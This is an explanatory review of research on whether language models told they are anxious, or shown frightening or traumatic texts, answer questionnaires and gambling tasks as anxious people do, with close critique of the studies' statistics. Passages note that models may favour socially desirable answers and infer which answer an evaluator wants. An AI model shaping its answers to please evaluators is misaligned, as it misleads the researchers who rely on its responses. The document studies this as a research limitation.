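# Whether a language model told it is anxious responds as anxious people do

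## Anxiety in people and what a match would require

Psychologists and computer scientists often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as stand-ins for human participants. In some experiments on anxiety, researchers tell a model that it is an anxious person, or show it a frightening passage, and then give it the questionnaires and decision tasks that psychologists give to people. If the model's answers change in the same way that anxious people's answers differ from calm people's, simulated people might help researchers to pilot a questionnaire or train a therapist. If the answers change in some other way, we learn about the model but little about anxious people. To tell which is the case, we need to know how anxious people differ from calm ones and what would count as a match.

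### Trait anxiety, state anxiety and three questionnaires

Anxiety is the anticipation of a future threat, and psychologists distinguish two kinds. State anxiety is how anxious a person is at a given moment, such as in a dentist's waiting room. Trait anxiety is a person's lasting tendency to find situations threatening and respond with anxiety. *Dimensionality and Measurement Invariance of the State-Trait Inventory* (Tindall, Curtis and Locke, 2021) describes the trait as a stable tendency to become state anxious. Someone high in trait anxiety may therefore be calm on a quiet afternoon. A model that reports the same high anxiety in every situation would imitate such a person poorly, even if its average score were correct.

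The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) is the oldest of the three questionnaires relevant here. Its publisher, Mind Garden, lists 40 items in two scales of 20 on its page *State-Trait Anxiety Inventory for Adults*. People rate how they feel right now on the state scale and how they generally feel on the trait scale. One trait item is about feeling not good enough. Each answer earns 1 to 4 points, so each scale runs from 20 to 80. Nineteen of the 40 items describe an absence of anxiety and are scored in reverse (*The role of cognitive factors and personality traits*). The reversed items help to expose respondents who agree with everything, which is a real risk with language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on these systems, cites evidence that a model may agree both that it is an extrovert and that it is an introvert. People's trait scores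 are fairly stable. *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (Mir, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) gives correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 between scores taken two months apart, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position.

Critics of the STAI object that its trait scale picks up depression as well as anxiety, and that it leaves out bodily symptoms. Ree, French and colleagues (2008), in *Distinguishing Cognitive and Somatic Dimensions of State and Trait Anxiety*, developed an alternative, the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA). People answer its 21 items twice, once for how they feel at the moment and once for how they feel in general. Ten items concern thoughts, such as worry and poor concentration, and eleven concern the body, such as trembling or a racing heart. One cognitive item, paraphrased, is about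 staying busy to avoid unpleasant thoughts. Each answer again scores 1 to 4 points, so totals on each form range from 21 to 84, though some researchers report the average per item instead. The same total can come from constant worry with a steady pulse or from sweating and shaking without much worry. Ree and colleagues found that the trait scales predict which situations will raise which kind of state anxiety in a given person.

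The somatic items are a poor fit for a language model, which has no body. Lin points out that human anxiety requires a persisting self, an experience of time and bodily consequences of threat, and that nobody has shown that current models have any of these. When a model reports a pounding heart, researchers can at most check whether the report resembles the answer a person fitting the description would give.

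The third questionnaire, the GAD-7, is a short clinical screen for generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues introduced it in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2006). People rate how often seven problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). One of the problems, paraphrased, is worry they could not control. Totals range from 0 to 21, with mild, moderate and severe anxiety starting at 5, 10 and 15. Two weeks is longer than a momentary state lasts and shorter than a trait does, but high scores tend to reflect long-lasting symptoms. Of 433 patients who scored 10 or more, 67% had had symptoms for at least six months.

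A high GAD-7 score does not establish that someone has generalised anxiety disorder. Spitzer and colleagues compared the scores of 965 primary care patients with diagnoses made by interviewers who had not seen the scores. Of the patients with the disorder, 89% scored 10 or more, as did 18% of those without it. Because only 73 patients had the disorder, they made up fewer than a third of those who scored 10 or more. An instruction to answer as someone with a GAD-7 score of 12 therefore describes a different and much more mixed group of people than an instruction to answer as someone with generalised anxiety disorder.

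### How a model produces an answer, and how researchers change it

A language model is a large neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a questionnaire item with four numbered options, the whole answer may be a single digit. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable continuation, so an identical prompt should give an identical answer, while at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs differ. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) used temperature 0 for answers to the STICSA and temperature 1 to get ten different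 anxious texts from the same request. Small changes to the prompt can also change the answers. Lin describes a case in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had attributed to a set of models.

Researchers can condition a model, which means changing its answers by giving it a trait or state, in four ways. With a persona prompt, the researcher tells the model to answer as a particular person, such as a very anxious student. With an emotion induction, the researcher gives the model a text or task before the test that is meant to produce an emotional state, such as an account of a frightening event. Further training adjusts the network on additional examples, such as anxious writing or the recorded answers of anxious people. Intervention on internal activity changes the numbers inside the network while it computes an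 answer, without changing the prompt or the training.

A simulated respondent is one run of a model answering as a described person, and the human reference sample is the group of real people whose answers serve for comparison. The choice of sample should depend on whether the model is given a persona prompt or an emotion induction. A persona prompt usually describes a trait, so the natural comparison is between people who score high and low on a trait scale. An emotion induction aims at a state, so the natural comparison is with people who have gone through a similar induction. Comparing a model that has just read a frightening story with people who have chronic anxiety confuses a state with a trait.

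### Five things a match could mean

The easiest kind of match to achieve is a difference between groups in the same direction. If anxious people rate a threat as more serious than calm people do, simulated anxious respondents should also rate it as more serious than simulated calm ones. A model whose answers shifted at random would pass this test half the time.

Matching the size of the difference is harder, and it requires a unit. Researchers commonly use the standardised difference, d:

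d = (mean of the anxious group − mean of the calm group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation measures how far members of a group typically lie from the group's average, so d expresses the gap between two groups relative to the ordinary differences among people within them. By convention, a d of 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. On the GAD-7, patients with the disorder averaged 14.4 points and patients without it averaged 4.9, with standard deviations of 4.7 and 4.8, so d is about 2. The two groups' scores still overlap somewhat, and the gap is this wide partly because the questionnaire and the diagnosis rest on the same symptoms. There is no reason to expect so wide a gap in how the two groups gamble or solve problems.

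A model can match the direction of anxiety's effect on people's responses but almost nothing else about it. As an invented example, suppose people and simulated respondents rate how threatening a situation is on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Invented data | Anxious mean | Calm mean | Raw gap | Standard deviation within groups | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Model's personas | 6.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.25 |

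The model's anxious respondents give higher ratings than its calm ones, as in people, but the raw gap is about six times too large. Its respondents also vary only slightly more than a quarter as much as people do, which makes d 23 times too large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked anxious person in the human sample gives a higher rating than a randomly picked calm person only about 61% of the time. Among the simulated respondents this happens practically every time, because the two groups do not overlap, and a single answer would be enough to sort them into anxious and calm.

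The example also shows that d can mislead on its own. A very high value may come from exaggerated group averages (caricature), too little variety inside each group (flattening), or both, as here. A model can also match the human d when its gap and standard deviation are both wrong. With a raw gap of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its d would be exactly 0.4, although both figures would be about four times too small. The value also depends on the denominator. In one comparison, Spitzer and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the entire sample, which is legitimate but increases with the gap between the groups. In the invented data, with groups of equal size, this leaves the human d at about 0.4 but lowers the model's from 9.25 to just under 2. With two equal groups, d calculated this way can never exceed 2, however extreme the caricature. Readers therefore need the means and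 standard deviations as well as d.

For this reason, the spread of scores is worth testing separately, but a model's scores can vary for different reasons than people's do. Coda-Forno and colleagues plotted STICSA scores for models and people side by side. Each human data point was one person, while each model data point was one run of the questionnaire with the four answer options in a different order. The spread in a model's scores therefore measured its sensitivity to the order of the options. Raising the temperature would add more variation, but only chance variation around the same description, whereas people with equal trait anxiety differ because they have different histories, temperaments and circumstances. A model's scores could have the same standard deviation as people's without reflecting differences of this kind.

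A fourth kind of match is covariation, meaning which answers or traits rise and fall together across respondents. In people, anxiety and depression are strongly correlated. Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between GAD-7 scores and a depression questionnaire, but 99 of the 169 patients with severe anxiety scores did not have severe depression scores. A simulation in which every very anxious respondent was also very depressed would capture the general tendency but misrepresent more than half of the severely anxious patients in that sample. Worry and bodily symptoms also tend to rise and fall together, but the STICSA measures them separately because they can vary separately. According to Lin, models may fail to match these patterns if training has made them favour socially desirable answers, because their responses to quite different items then bunch together and several distinct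 traits collapse into a single general factor.

The last kind of match concerns the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour, which is often weak in people. The GAD-7 score correlated 0.27 with the number of days on which patients reported being unable to carry on as usual and 0.22 with their visits to a doctor. In *Multidimensional assessment of anxiety through the State-Trait Inventory*, Barros, Figueiredo and colleagues (2022) compared people with high and low STICSA scores in emotional situations. They found that scores on the cognitive trait scale went with differences in how aroused people said they felt, while scores on the somatic scale also went with differences in measured bodily responses. A model's questionnaire answers may have no bearing on what it then does in a task, a disconnect that Lin lists among the main threats to this research. The link could also be much too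 strong, so that a simulated respondent with a high score behaves anxiously every time, which real people with high scores do not.

Success on one of the five is weak evidence of success on the others, and which of them matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know only which of two groups will find a form more stressful may need only the direction to match, while someone estimating how many patients would cross a clinical cut-off needs the averages and the spread to match too. Lin adds that, for all five, the agreement with human data must hold when prompt format and task design change in ways that should not matter. Passing that test would still not show how the model produced its answers, since it may be giving the answer that its training text makes likely for an anxious person (extrapolation from text) without any process that resembles anxiety.

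### What the human evidence says about exploration

All of this assumes a settled human result for the model to match. One more or less exists for questionnaire scores, but the assumption is less secure for behaviour, as research on exploration shows. Exploration here means trying an option with an uncertain payoff instead of staying with the one that has paid best so far. Psychologists study it with "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between imitation slot machines.

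Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, had 501 people play such a game and then repeated the experiment with another 484. Each machine carried a label saying whether its average payout was stable or fluctuating, so players knew in advance which of the two was harder to predict. The researchers then modelled each choice as follows:

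P(choose option 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the difference in estimated value between the two machines, RU is how much more uncertain the first machine is than the second, TU is the total uncertainty of both, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. The weight w₂ measures directed exploration, which means preferring an option because one knows less about it. It averaged 0.137 in the first experiment and 0.209 in the second. For each standard deviation increase in somatic (bodily) trait anxiety, it fell by 0.070 in the first and 0.050 in the second, so people with more somatic anxiety sought out the more uncertain machine less. In the second experiment, where players also rated their confidence, those people tended to underestimate how much the two machines differed in uncertainty. Cognitive anxiety had no detectable effect in either experiment. The somatic result is more credible because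 it appeared in both experiments, but the evidence is not overwhelming, since the p-values were 0.034 and 0.032 without any correction for the number of effects tested.

Witte, Wise and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Exploring the unexplored*, where people who worried more explored more. Their task had many options, neighbouring options gave similar rewards, and exploring too freely carried a risk. From their modelling, they attributed the extra exploration to a preference for novel options rather than to more random choice. In a second study, they used an exercise inspired by psychotherapy to reduce worry, and concluded that worry may be a cause of the extra exploration.

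Fan and colleagues found no link in either direction between exploration and their cognitive factor, which covered worry and rumination. This does not quite fit the idea that the two findings differ because bodily anxiety reduces exploration while worry increases it, though that remains possible. Differences between the tasks may be a better explanation. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* covers six studies of anxiety. The three that found more exploration all used standard bandit tasks, while the three that found less used other designs, including bandits whose payouts drift. Six studies are limited evidence, however. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* suggests instead that bodily anxiety may reduce the desire for information when it is free and increase it when it has a cost.

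*Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* reports less directed exploration in people with more severe depression and state anxiety. Much of the effect came from these people exploring more than others in games where exploring could not benefit them, which narrowed the contrast with games where it could. The result therefore supports Fan and colleagues less than it first seems to.

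These tasks may also not measure a stable characteristic. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports on people who completed three bandit tasks in two sessions. The test–retest reliability of directed exploration was 0.30 in one task and about 0.51 in the other two, well below the usual figures for the STAI trait scale. Correlations in directed exploration between tasks were only 0.12 to 0.39. After refining their measures, the researchers found no significant relation between exploration and a combined factor for anxiety and depression. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, a larger comparison of methods with 678 participants, also found very little agreement between behavioural measures of exploration, although each was reasonably stable over a month.

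A researcher testing a language model could therefore report a match with anxious people whether an anxious persona explores less than a calm one, citing Fan and colleagues, or more, citing Witte and colleagues. Avoiding this requires deciding beforehand which component of anxiety to test, and giving the model the same task as the people whose behaviour it is supposed to reproduce.

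## Frightening stories and anxiety questionnaire scores

Coda-Forno and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in April 2023 and a revised version in 2024. They gave a language model an emotional text, then an anxiety questionnaire, and measured how far its score moved. Two later teams used the same method, one with stories of trauma and the other with texts for seven emotions. Frightening text reliably raises a model's score, sometimes almost to the top of the scale. It is harder to judge how closely this resembles what happens in people, because the researchers took most of the human results they used for comparison from earlier work.

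### Which models answer the STICSA consistently

Coda-Forno and colleagues varied the order of the answer options, because a questionnaire score means little if the model is reacting to the layout of the question. They also reworded the STICSA items. The STICSA dates from 2008, so its exact sentences are probably in the models' training data, and a model might give a memorized answer regardless of the rest of the prompt.

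The first version of the paper covers only GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The revision covers twelve models, six of which answered consistently. Those six were among the newest at the time and included GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. The other six models' scores would reflect the order of the answer options as much as anxiety, so there would be no point in comparing them with people's scores.

The two versions also differ on how anxious a model appears when nobody has tried to upset it. In the first version, GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people who took the same questionnaire. The researchers suggested that internet text may contain more anxious statements than happy ones. In the revision, the six consistent models had scores comparable to people's, so language models do not generally start out with high scores.

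The people in this comparison took the same test, but no one tried to induce an emotion in them first. The result also covers only the average score, not how much scores varied.

### Anxious texts and biased answers

Psychologists often induce an emotion in the laboratory by asking people to recall and describe an emotional event from their own lives. Coda-Forno and colleagues adapted this procedure by asking the model to describe something that made it feel sad and anxious, or something that made it feel happy and relaxed. In the neutral condition, they asked it to tell them something it knew. They then placed the model's reply, a paragraph of roughly 100 words, before the test question.

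The neutral replies are short encyclopaedia entries on subjects such as mammoths, Antarctica and legislatures with two chambers. The anxious ones are first-person accounts of job interviews, deadlines and unfamiliar places. Two of the ten replies were mainly about public speaking when the researchers asked for something that made the model "a little anxious", compared with nearly all of them when they asked for something that made it "very anxious". The stronger request therefore changed the topic as well as the strength of the feeling. Many of the replies also mention a pounding heart or sweating palms. The STICSA includes questions about such symptoms, so some of the texts come close to supplying the answers.

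The bias test used an existing set of ambiguous scenarios. In one, the narrator saw a grandson and grandfather outside a shop trying to book a ride by phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there is not enough information, and "the grandfather" counts as biased. Other scenarios concerned gender, nationality, race and ethnicity, and social class.

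In the first version of the paper, GPT-3.5 gave the fewest biased answers after a neutral text. Compared with a neutral text, an anxious one raised the odds of a biased answer by about 42% (a regression coefficient of 0.35), and a happy one raised them by about 13%. Anxious texts produced more bias than happy ones in all five categories, with the largest gap for race and ethnicity and the smallest for social class.

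The anxious texts are unlikely to have increased bias simply by making GPT-3.5 worse at answering questions. The researchers tested this by giving the model versions of the scenarios that contained the answer, for example by stating that the grandson was the uncomfortable one. They kept only the scenarios that the model answered correctly in this form, then counted how often it switched to the stereotyped answer when the information was missing. Anxious texts still produced more bias than neutral or happy ones.

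Happy texts also increased bias, which is harder to explain as an effect of anxiety. Part of the effect seems to come from emotional or personal writing of any kind. The neutral texts were also impersonal statements of fact, so they differed from the others in more than emotional content. The researchers acknowledged that asking the model for something it knows may have prepared it for tasks that depend on knowledge. Comparing the anxious texts with the happy ones avoids this problem, and the odds of a biased answer differed by about 27% between them.

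They also varied the strength of the induction, using ten requests that ranged from very happy to very anxious, with three texts for each. The intended strength of a text correlated 0.78 with the STICSA score that followed it, but only 0.35 with the amount of bias. The STICSA score itself correlated 0.31 with bias, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation in bias between texts. The published p-values for the two weaker correlations are 0.006 and 0.003, but ordinary correlations of this size across 30 texts would have p-values of about 0.06 and 0.09. The published figures must rest on more data points or a different calculation.

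A weak link between the model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour does not necessarily make it realistic, even though anxiety scores also predict people's behaviour only weakly. The human correlations describe differences between people, while the model's correlations describe differences between texts that a single model had read, so the two could be equal by coincidence.

No people took the bias test after the same induction. Coda-Forno and colleagues instead cited earlier studies that linked fear or anxiety in people to more implicit racial bias and more stereotyping, so at most the model matched people in the direction of the effect. The researchers wanted to use the methods of psychiatry to find out when models misbehave, and did not propose GPT-3.5 as a substitute for anxious people. They advised wording prompts as factually and neutrally as possible, and added that nobody knows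 how the induced states lead to the changes in behaviour.

### The exploration result that left the title

The first version was titled *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*. The claim about exploration came from a bandit task with two options. GPT-3.5 stayed less often with the option that had given the most reward, and collected less reward, after an anxious text than after a happy one. The revision is titled *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, and its abstract covers only the questionnaire and the bias test.

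The researchers did not publicly retract the finding, and the paper's later history does little to explain the change. Witte (2025), in *CV Kristin Witte*, listed the paper under its new title as under review in July 2025, while Coda-Forno's website lists it under the old title as a preprint. The result may not have appeared in the newer models, or the researchers may have wanted a more focused paper. Either way, they no longer present it as a main result, and because it concerns one early model, it does not establish what language models do in general.

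It was also unclear which human result GPT-3.5's behavior matched. Aberg, Toren and Paz (2021) found that people with higher trait anxiety also explored more, and that the extra exploration reduced their earnings. But their participants chose among three options with changing payoffs and differed in a lasting trait, whereas GPT-3.5 had just produced an anxious paragraph. Fan and colleagues used two options, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did, and found less directed exploration in people with more bodily anxiety. GPT-3.5 would also have explored more and earned less if the anxious texts had merely made its choices more random.

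### Trauma stories and relaxation texts for GPT-4

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues moved from everyday worries to trauma. Three of them had also worked on the earlier paper, so the test was not fully independent. They gave the state scale of the STAI to a November 2023 version of GPT-4, set to temperature 0.

The researchers prepared five stories of about 300 words, each told in the first person by someone who had lived through a traumatic event. One, a military story, came from material used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-4 drafted the other four, about a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster and an attack by a stranger, and two of the researchers edited them. They also prepared five relaxation texts of the same length, modelled on mindfulness exercises for veterans with post-traumatic stress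 disorder. One directed attention to the body, two described a sunset or a winter landscape, one was generic, and GPT-4 wrote the last as an exercise for chatbots.

The model received each of the 20 questionnaire items in a separate request. Baseline requests contained only the instructions and the item. The second condition added a trauma story before the item, and the third added a trauma story followed by a relaxation text. Each request in these two conditions therefore included the story again, whereas a person would read it once and might calm down somewhat while filling in the form.

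GPT-4 averaged 30.8 at baseline, 67.8 after a trauma story, and 44.4 after a trauma story followed by a relaxation text. The published figure of 44.4 appears to be slightly too low, because the researchers' table lists 47.6 for the sunset text, whose five scores average 52. All 25 individual scores average 45.3, and the table below uses those scores.

| Story | Mean after the story | Mean after the story and a relaxation text | Fall |
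|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 61.6 | 40.2 | 21.4 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 41.8 | 23.2 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.6 | 27.8 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| Military | 77.2 | 61.6 | 15.6 |
| All five | 67.8 | 45.3 | 22.5 |

The correction is small, but it puts the average just inside the range the researchers treated as high anxiety (45 or more) rather than moderate anxiety (38 to 44). Scores also varied widely around this average. After the military story, the sunset and winter texts left the score at 70. After the other four stories, the chatbot exercise brought the score to between 31 and 37, close to the baseline.

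Neither a tendency to agree nor the length of the added text explains these scores. Because of the reversed items, a model that agreed with everything would score around 50. To reach 77, GPT-4 had to agree with nearly all the anxious items and reject nearly all the calm ones. A neutral passage about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any of the trauma stories did. Replacing the relaxation text with part of a vacuum cleaner manual lowered the score less than any of the relaxation texts did, although the manual put just as much distance between the story and the question.

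These controls do not show that the effect is specific to anxiety. The team did not give GPT-4 sad, disgusting or infuriating stories, or questionnaires about other emotions. A model that rated every unpleasant feeling higher after any unpleasant story would have produced the same results.

Ben-Zion and colleagues had no people read the trauma stories or the relaxation texts. They instead compared GPT-4 with published cut-offs from a paper on patients receiving injections into the eye. By these cut-offs, a person with a score of 67.8 would count as highly anxious, but we can't tell from them how anxious a person would become after reading 300 words about a stranger's car accident. The average reader seems unlikely to come anywhere near the top of the scale. If so, GPT-4 reacted in the right direction but far too strongly. It may have answered as the story's narrator would, rather than as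 a reader, in which case the proper comparison would be with people who had recently been through such an event.

A standardised difference does not fix the comparison either. Dividing the 37-point rise by the published standard deviations gives a d of more than 5, but those standard deviations reflect the order of the answer options and the choice of story, not differences between individuals.

Ben-Zion and colleagues wrote that they used "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers and that language models clearly cannot experience emotions in a human way. In an interview for Marketplace's *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety study finds* (2025), Ben-Zion said that models mirror people because they learned from human text. Their paper is less careful where it refers to "taking Chat-GPT to therapy" and concludes that emotional text negatively affects GPT-4.

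The researchers also expected relaxation texts to reduce the biases that anxious prompts produce, but they measured only questionnaire scores, so they could not tell whether GPT-4's behaviour improved. They cited the 2023 version of Coda-Forno and colleagues' paper, which still included the choice task, to support the idea that anxiety harms a model's performance. The University of Zurich, where several of the researchers work, listed other models, other languages and longer conversations among the open questions.

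### Seven emotions and a proposal for psychiatry

Wekenborg, Michels and colleagues proposed in *Large language models as models of human psychopathology* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) that researchers could use language models as experimental systems for psychiatry, much as biologists use cell cultures or mice. *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), an announcement from the lead researchers' university, TU Dresden, describes tests on six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama. The team used standard texts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress, and measured each with rating scales of the kind psychologists use. They then gave the models mindfulness-based texts, such as a breathing exercise, and the ratings fell.

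Two outside experts commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*. Héctor Aceituno Cea, a neurosurgeon, noted that a neutral text lowered the ratings much less than the mindfulness exercise did, as Ben-Zion and colleagues found with the vacuum cleaner manual. Sadness, anger and disgust still stayed above their baseline levels after the exercise. The team ran each condition five times at a temperature of 0.5, and Aceituno Cea considered five runs too few to support some of the striking percentages in the paper. Alba María Mármol Romero, who studies AI and mental health at the University of Jaén, said that small changes in wording or in the order of the options can completely change a model's answers. She added that models tend to infer which answer the evaluator wants, a limitation that Wekenborg and colleagues acknowledge.

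In the most interesting result, which went beyond rating scales, a model completed sentences more negatively after a text that induced sadness. Wekenborg and colleagues tested this in only one model. The university compares the effect with the negative bias known from research on depression, but this likens a briefly induced state to a lasting disorder. To support the comparison, the researchers would need to show that sad texts change the model's sentences the way depression changes people's, and not just the way a sad mood does.

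As in the other two studies, the comparison with people relies on earlier research, in this case procedures that psychologists had validated on people. The researchers present the models as an addition to studies of people, not a replacement. They say that the models have no real emotions and answer from patterns in their training data. They leave open how far the findings transfer to human behaviour. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), they also concede that the models may be following an expected narrative, with their questionnaire answers only continuing the story.

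The proposal to try out new therapies on models needs stronger evidence than a fall in ratings after a breathing exercise. A model would be useful for this only if treatments ranked in the same order for it as for people, including treatments that work badly. Ben-Zion and colleagues' five relaxation texts would be a convenient first test. GPT-4's score fell most after the exercise written for chatbots and least after the winter landscape. If people who had read the same stories responded best to the winter landscape, a therapist who relied on the model would choose the wrong text. None of these studies tested the texts on people, so we do not know whether the ranking would hold for them.

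Another reason to test the texts on people is that language models helped write many of them. GPT-3.5 wrote the anxious paragraphs in Coda-Forno and colleagues' first version, GPT-4 drafted most of the trauma stories, and Wekenborg and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write their prompts. A model may use the words it associates most strongly with an emotion, and these could affect a model's score more than a person's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the military story, which did not originate with GPT-4, had the largest effect of the five trauma stories.

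GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their scores are best treated as historical. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), more recent models answered open questions in the role of therapy clients and then completed a long series of questionnaires, including a worry questionnaire, the GAD-7 and a scale for postnatal depression. The researchers deliberately supplied no story of trauma, because they wanted to see what accounts of themselves the models would develop unprompted. The study therefore extends the use of anxiety questionnaires to newer models, but it does not test whether a frightening story still changes scores as much as it did in GPT-4.

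## Emotions and risk attitudes in gambling tasks

Several teams have tested conditioned models on decisions about money and danger, not just on questionnaires. People have played most of these games too, so in principle the results can be compared directly. The effect depends heavily on the kind of conditioning. Telling some models to act fearful nearly stops them from gambling, while an angry paragraph before a long game has no consistent effect on average.

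### Angry and anxious agents in the Iowa Gambling Task

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays money, and some also carry a penalty. In the standard version, the decks work as follows.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Average result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | −$250 |
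| B | $100 | Rare, larger | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | +$250 |

Players do not know any of this in advance and have to learn from the penalties that the higher-paying decks lose money over time. The usual score is the number of cards drawn from decks C and D minus the number drawn from A and B, so drawing equally from the two pairs scores 0.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the game to agents, here meaning language models that choose repeatedly and see the result of each choice. Before the game, they asked the model to imagine a scene of about 100 words that would make it feel strongly happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. In one angry scene, a friend loses a job to someone who contributed nothing. The researchers placed the scene in the conversation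 as the model's own answer to a question about how it was feeling, then explained the rules. The procedure closely resembles the one Coda-Forno and colleagues used.

As a check on the induction, six small open models rated the scenes for pleasantness and arousal. They rated the anxious scenes as unpleasant and high in arousal, as expected. Three people also sorted 80 scenes into the four emotions and got 73, 76 and 79 right. But the models were told to rate the emotion expressed in the scene, not their own. The prompt also included reference points, one of which placed a story of anxiety or panic at the unpleasant, high-arousal end of the scales. The check therefore shows that the models can write recognisably anxious scenes, but not that an emotional state carries over into the game.

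The four models that went on to play were OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some agents saw only a list of past results, others also wrote brief reasoning before each choice, and a third type kept notes on strategy. Each combination of model and agent type played 18 games per condition. The note-keeping agents learned at the pace closest to people's.

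Although anxiety passed the check, the published statistics on the game compare only anger with a neutral condition. Ho and colleagues focused on anger because its ratings were far from neutral and tightly clustered, but the anxious scenes were nearly as far from neutral (0.72 on their measure, against 0.76 for anger). Their conclusion that "induced emotion" does not change average performance is therefore poorly supported for anxiety. They also missed a chance to check whether Coda-Forno and colleagues' result, that anxious text increases exploration, holds in newer models.

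Anger produced about as many significant results as chance would. Of 48 comparisons, covering four outcomes for each of 12 combinations of model and agent, two had p-values below 0.05, and two or three would be expected if anger had no effect. The tests could have missed a moderate effect, however. For the note-keeping agents, they could reliably detect only a shift of at least three or four choices in a block of 20. In another combination, Qwen2.5-7B drew equally often from good and bad decks over the first 40 rounds of every neutral game, so there was no learning for anger to disrupt.

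Ho and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier experiment in which happy people improved more sharply than sad people early in the game. I would not put much weight on that contrast, because we can't infer how angry people differ from calm ones from a difference between happy and sad people.

Anger did have effects in particular conditions. Among GPT-oss-20b agents that kept notes and chose badly in the first 20 rounds, the angry ones recovered less in the next 20 than the neutral ones. Qwen3-4B showed a weak version of the same pattern. Among agents that saw only past results, anger made the two Qwen models try fewer decks in the first ten rounds (d of −0.85 and −0.87), but made GPT-oss-20b and Llama try more (0.33 and 0.56). The angry Qwen2.5-7B also settled on a single deck about 11 rounds sooner. None of these changes in early exploration reliably led to better or worse choices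 later. The researchers looked for these effects after finding no general pattern, so the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

One of the later analyses would be useful for anxiety. Ho and colleagues modelled each choice as follows:

P(choose deck d) ∝ exp(βμ + γσ)

Here μ is the average result from that deck so far, and σ is larger for decks the agent has tried less often. The weight β measures how strongly past results guide the choice, and γ measures attraction to uncertain decks. In GPT-oss-20b agents that kept notes, anger lowered β in rounds 21 to 30 and may have raised γ between rounds 20 and 40. Fan and colleagues found that the weight equivalent to γ was lower in people with more somatic anxiety. Fitting the same model to anxious agents would show whether their γ is also lower.

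### Fear from a prompt and fear from a vector

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested fear in *Sparks of Rationality* and induced it in two ways. One was a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a person experiencing fear, with statements about not feeling safe and expecting bad things to happen. The other was an intervention on the model's internal activity.

While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers for many texts labelled fearful or neutral and find the direction in which the two sets differ. This direction is the emotion vector, v. They then add it to the model's activity, h, as the model reads and writes:

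new h = h + β × v ÷ (length of v)

In this formula, β sets how strongly the vector is added and is unrelated to the β in the card game. Tak and colleagues' main model was Qwen3-4B. For this model, they took the labelled texts from an existing collection and added the vector in layers 25 and 26, usually with a strength of 35. The model receives no instruction to act afraid.

The central test offered a certain amount or a gamble, for example $50 for certain or a 55% chance of $100. This gamble is worth $55 on average. The researchers varied the amounts and probabilities and fitted a curve to the choices:

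P(gamble) = logistic(τ × ΔEV + b)

ΔEV is the average value of the gamble minus the certain amount, τ is the model's sensitivity to that difference, and b is its general willingness to gamble. A person who becomes more cautious but responds to the amounts about as much as before would have a lower b and a similar τ.

With step-by-step reasoning switched on and no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B gambled almost exactly when the gamble was worth more than the certain amount. The fear prompt almost stopped it from gambling, while an anger prompt made it accept gambles that were worth less. The fear vector also made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on the payoff, and a stronger vector produced a larger shift. In the human studies that Tak and colleagues cite, fear tends to make people choose more safely and anger tends to make them take more risks. Both prompting and the vector therefore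 shifted the model's choices in the same direction as people's, but prompting exaggerated the effect.

The difference was just as clear for gambles with equal chances of winning and losing money. Fear makes people more sensitive to losses in such gambles. With the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B rejected every gamble, so the researchers could not estimate how heavily it weighed losses. With the vector, it accepted a possible loss only when offered an extra gain. The neutral model was a poor baseline, though, because it showed little of the loss aversion that most people have.

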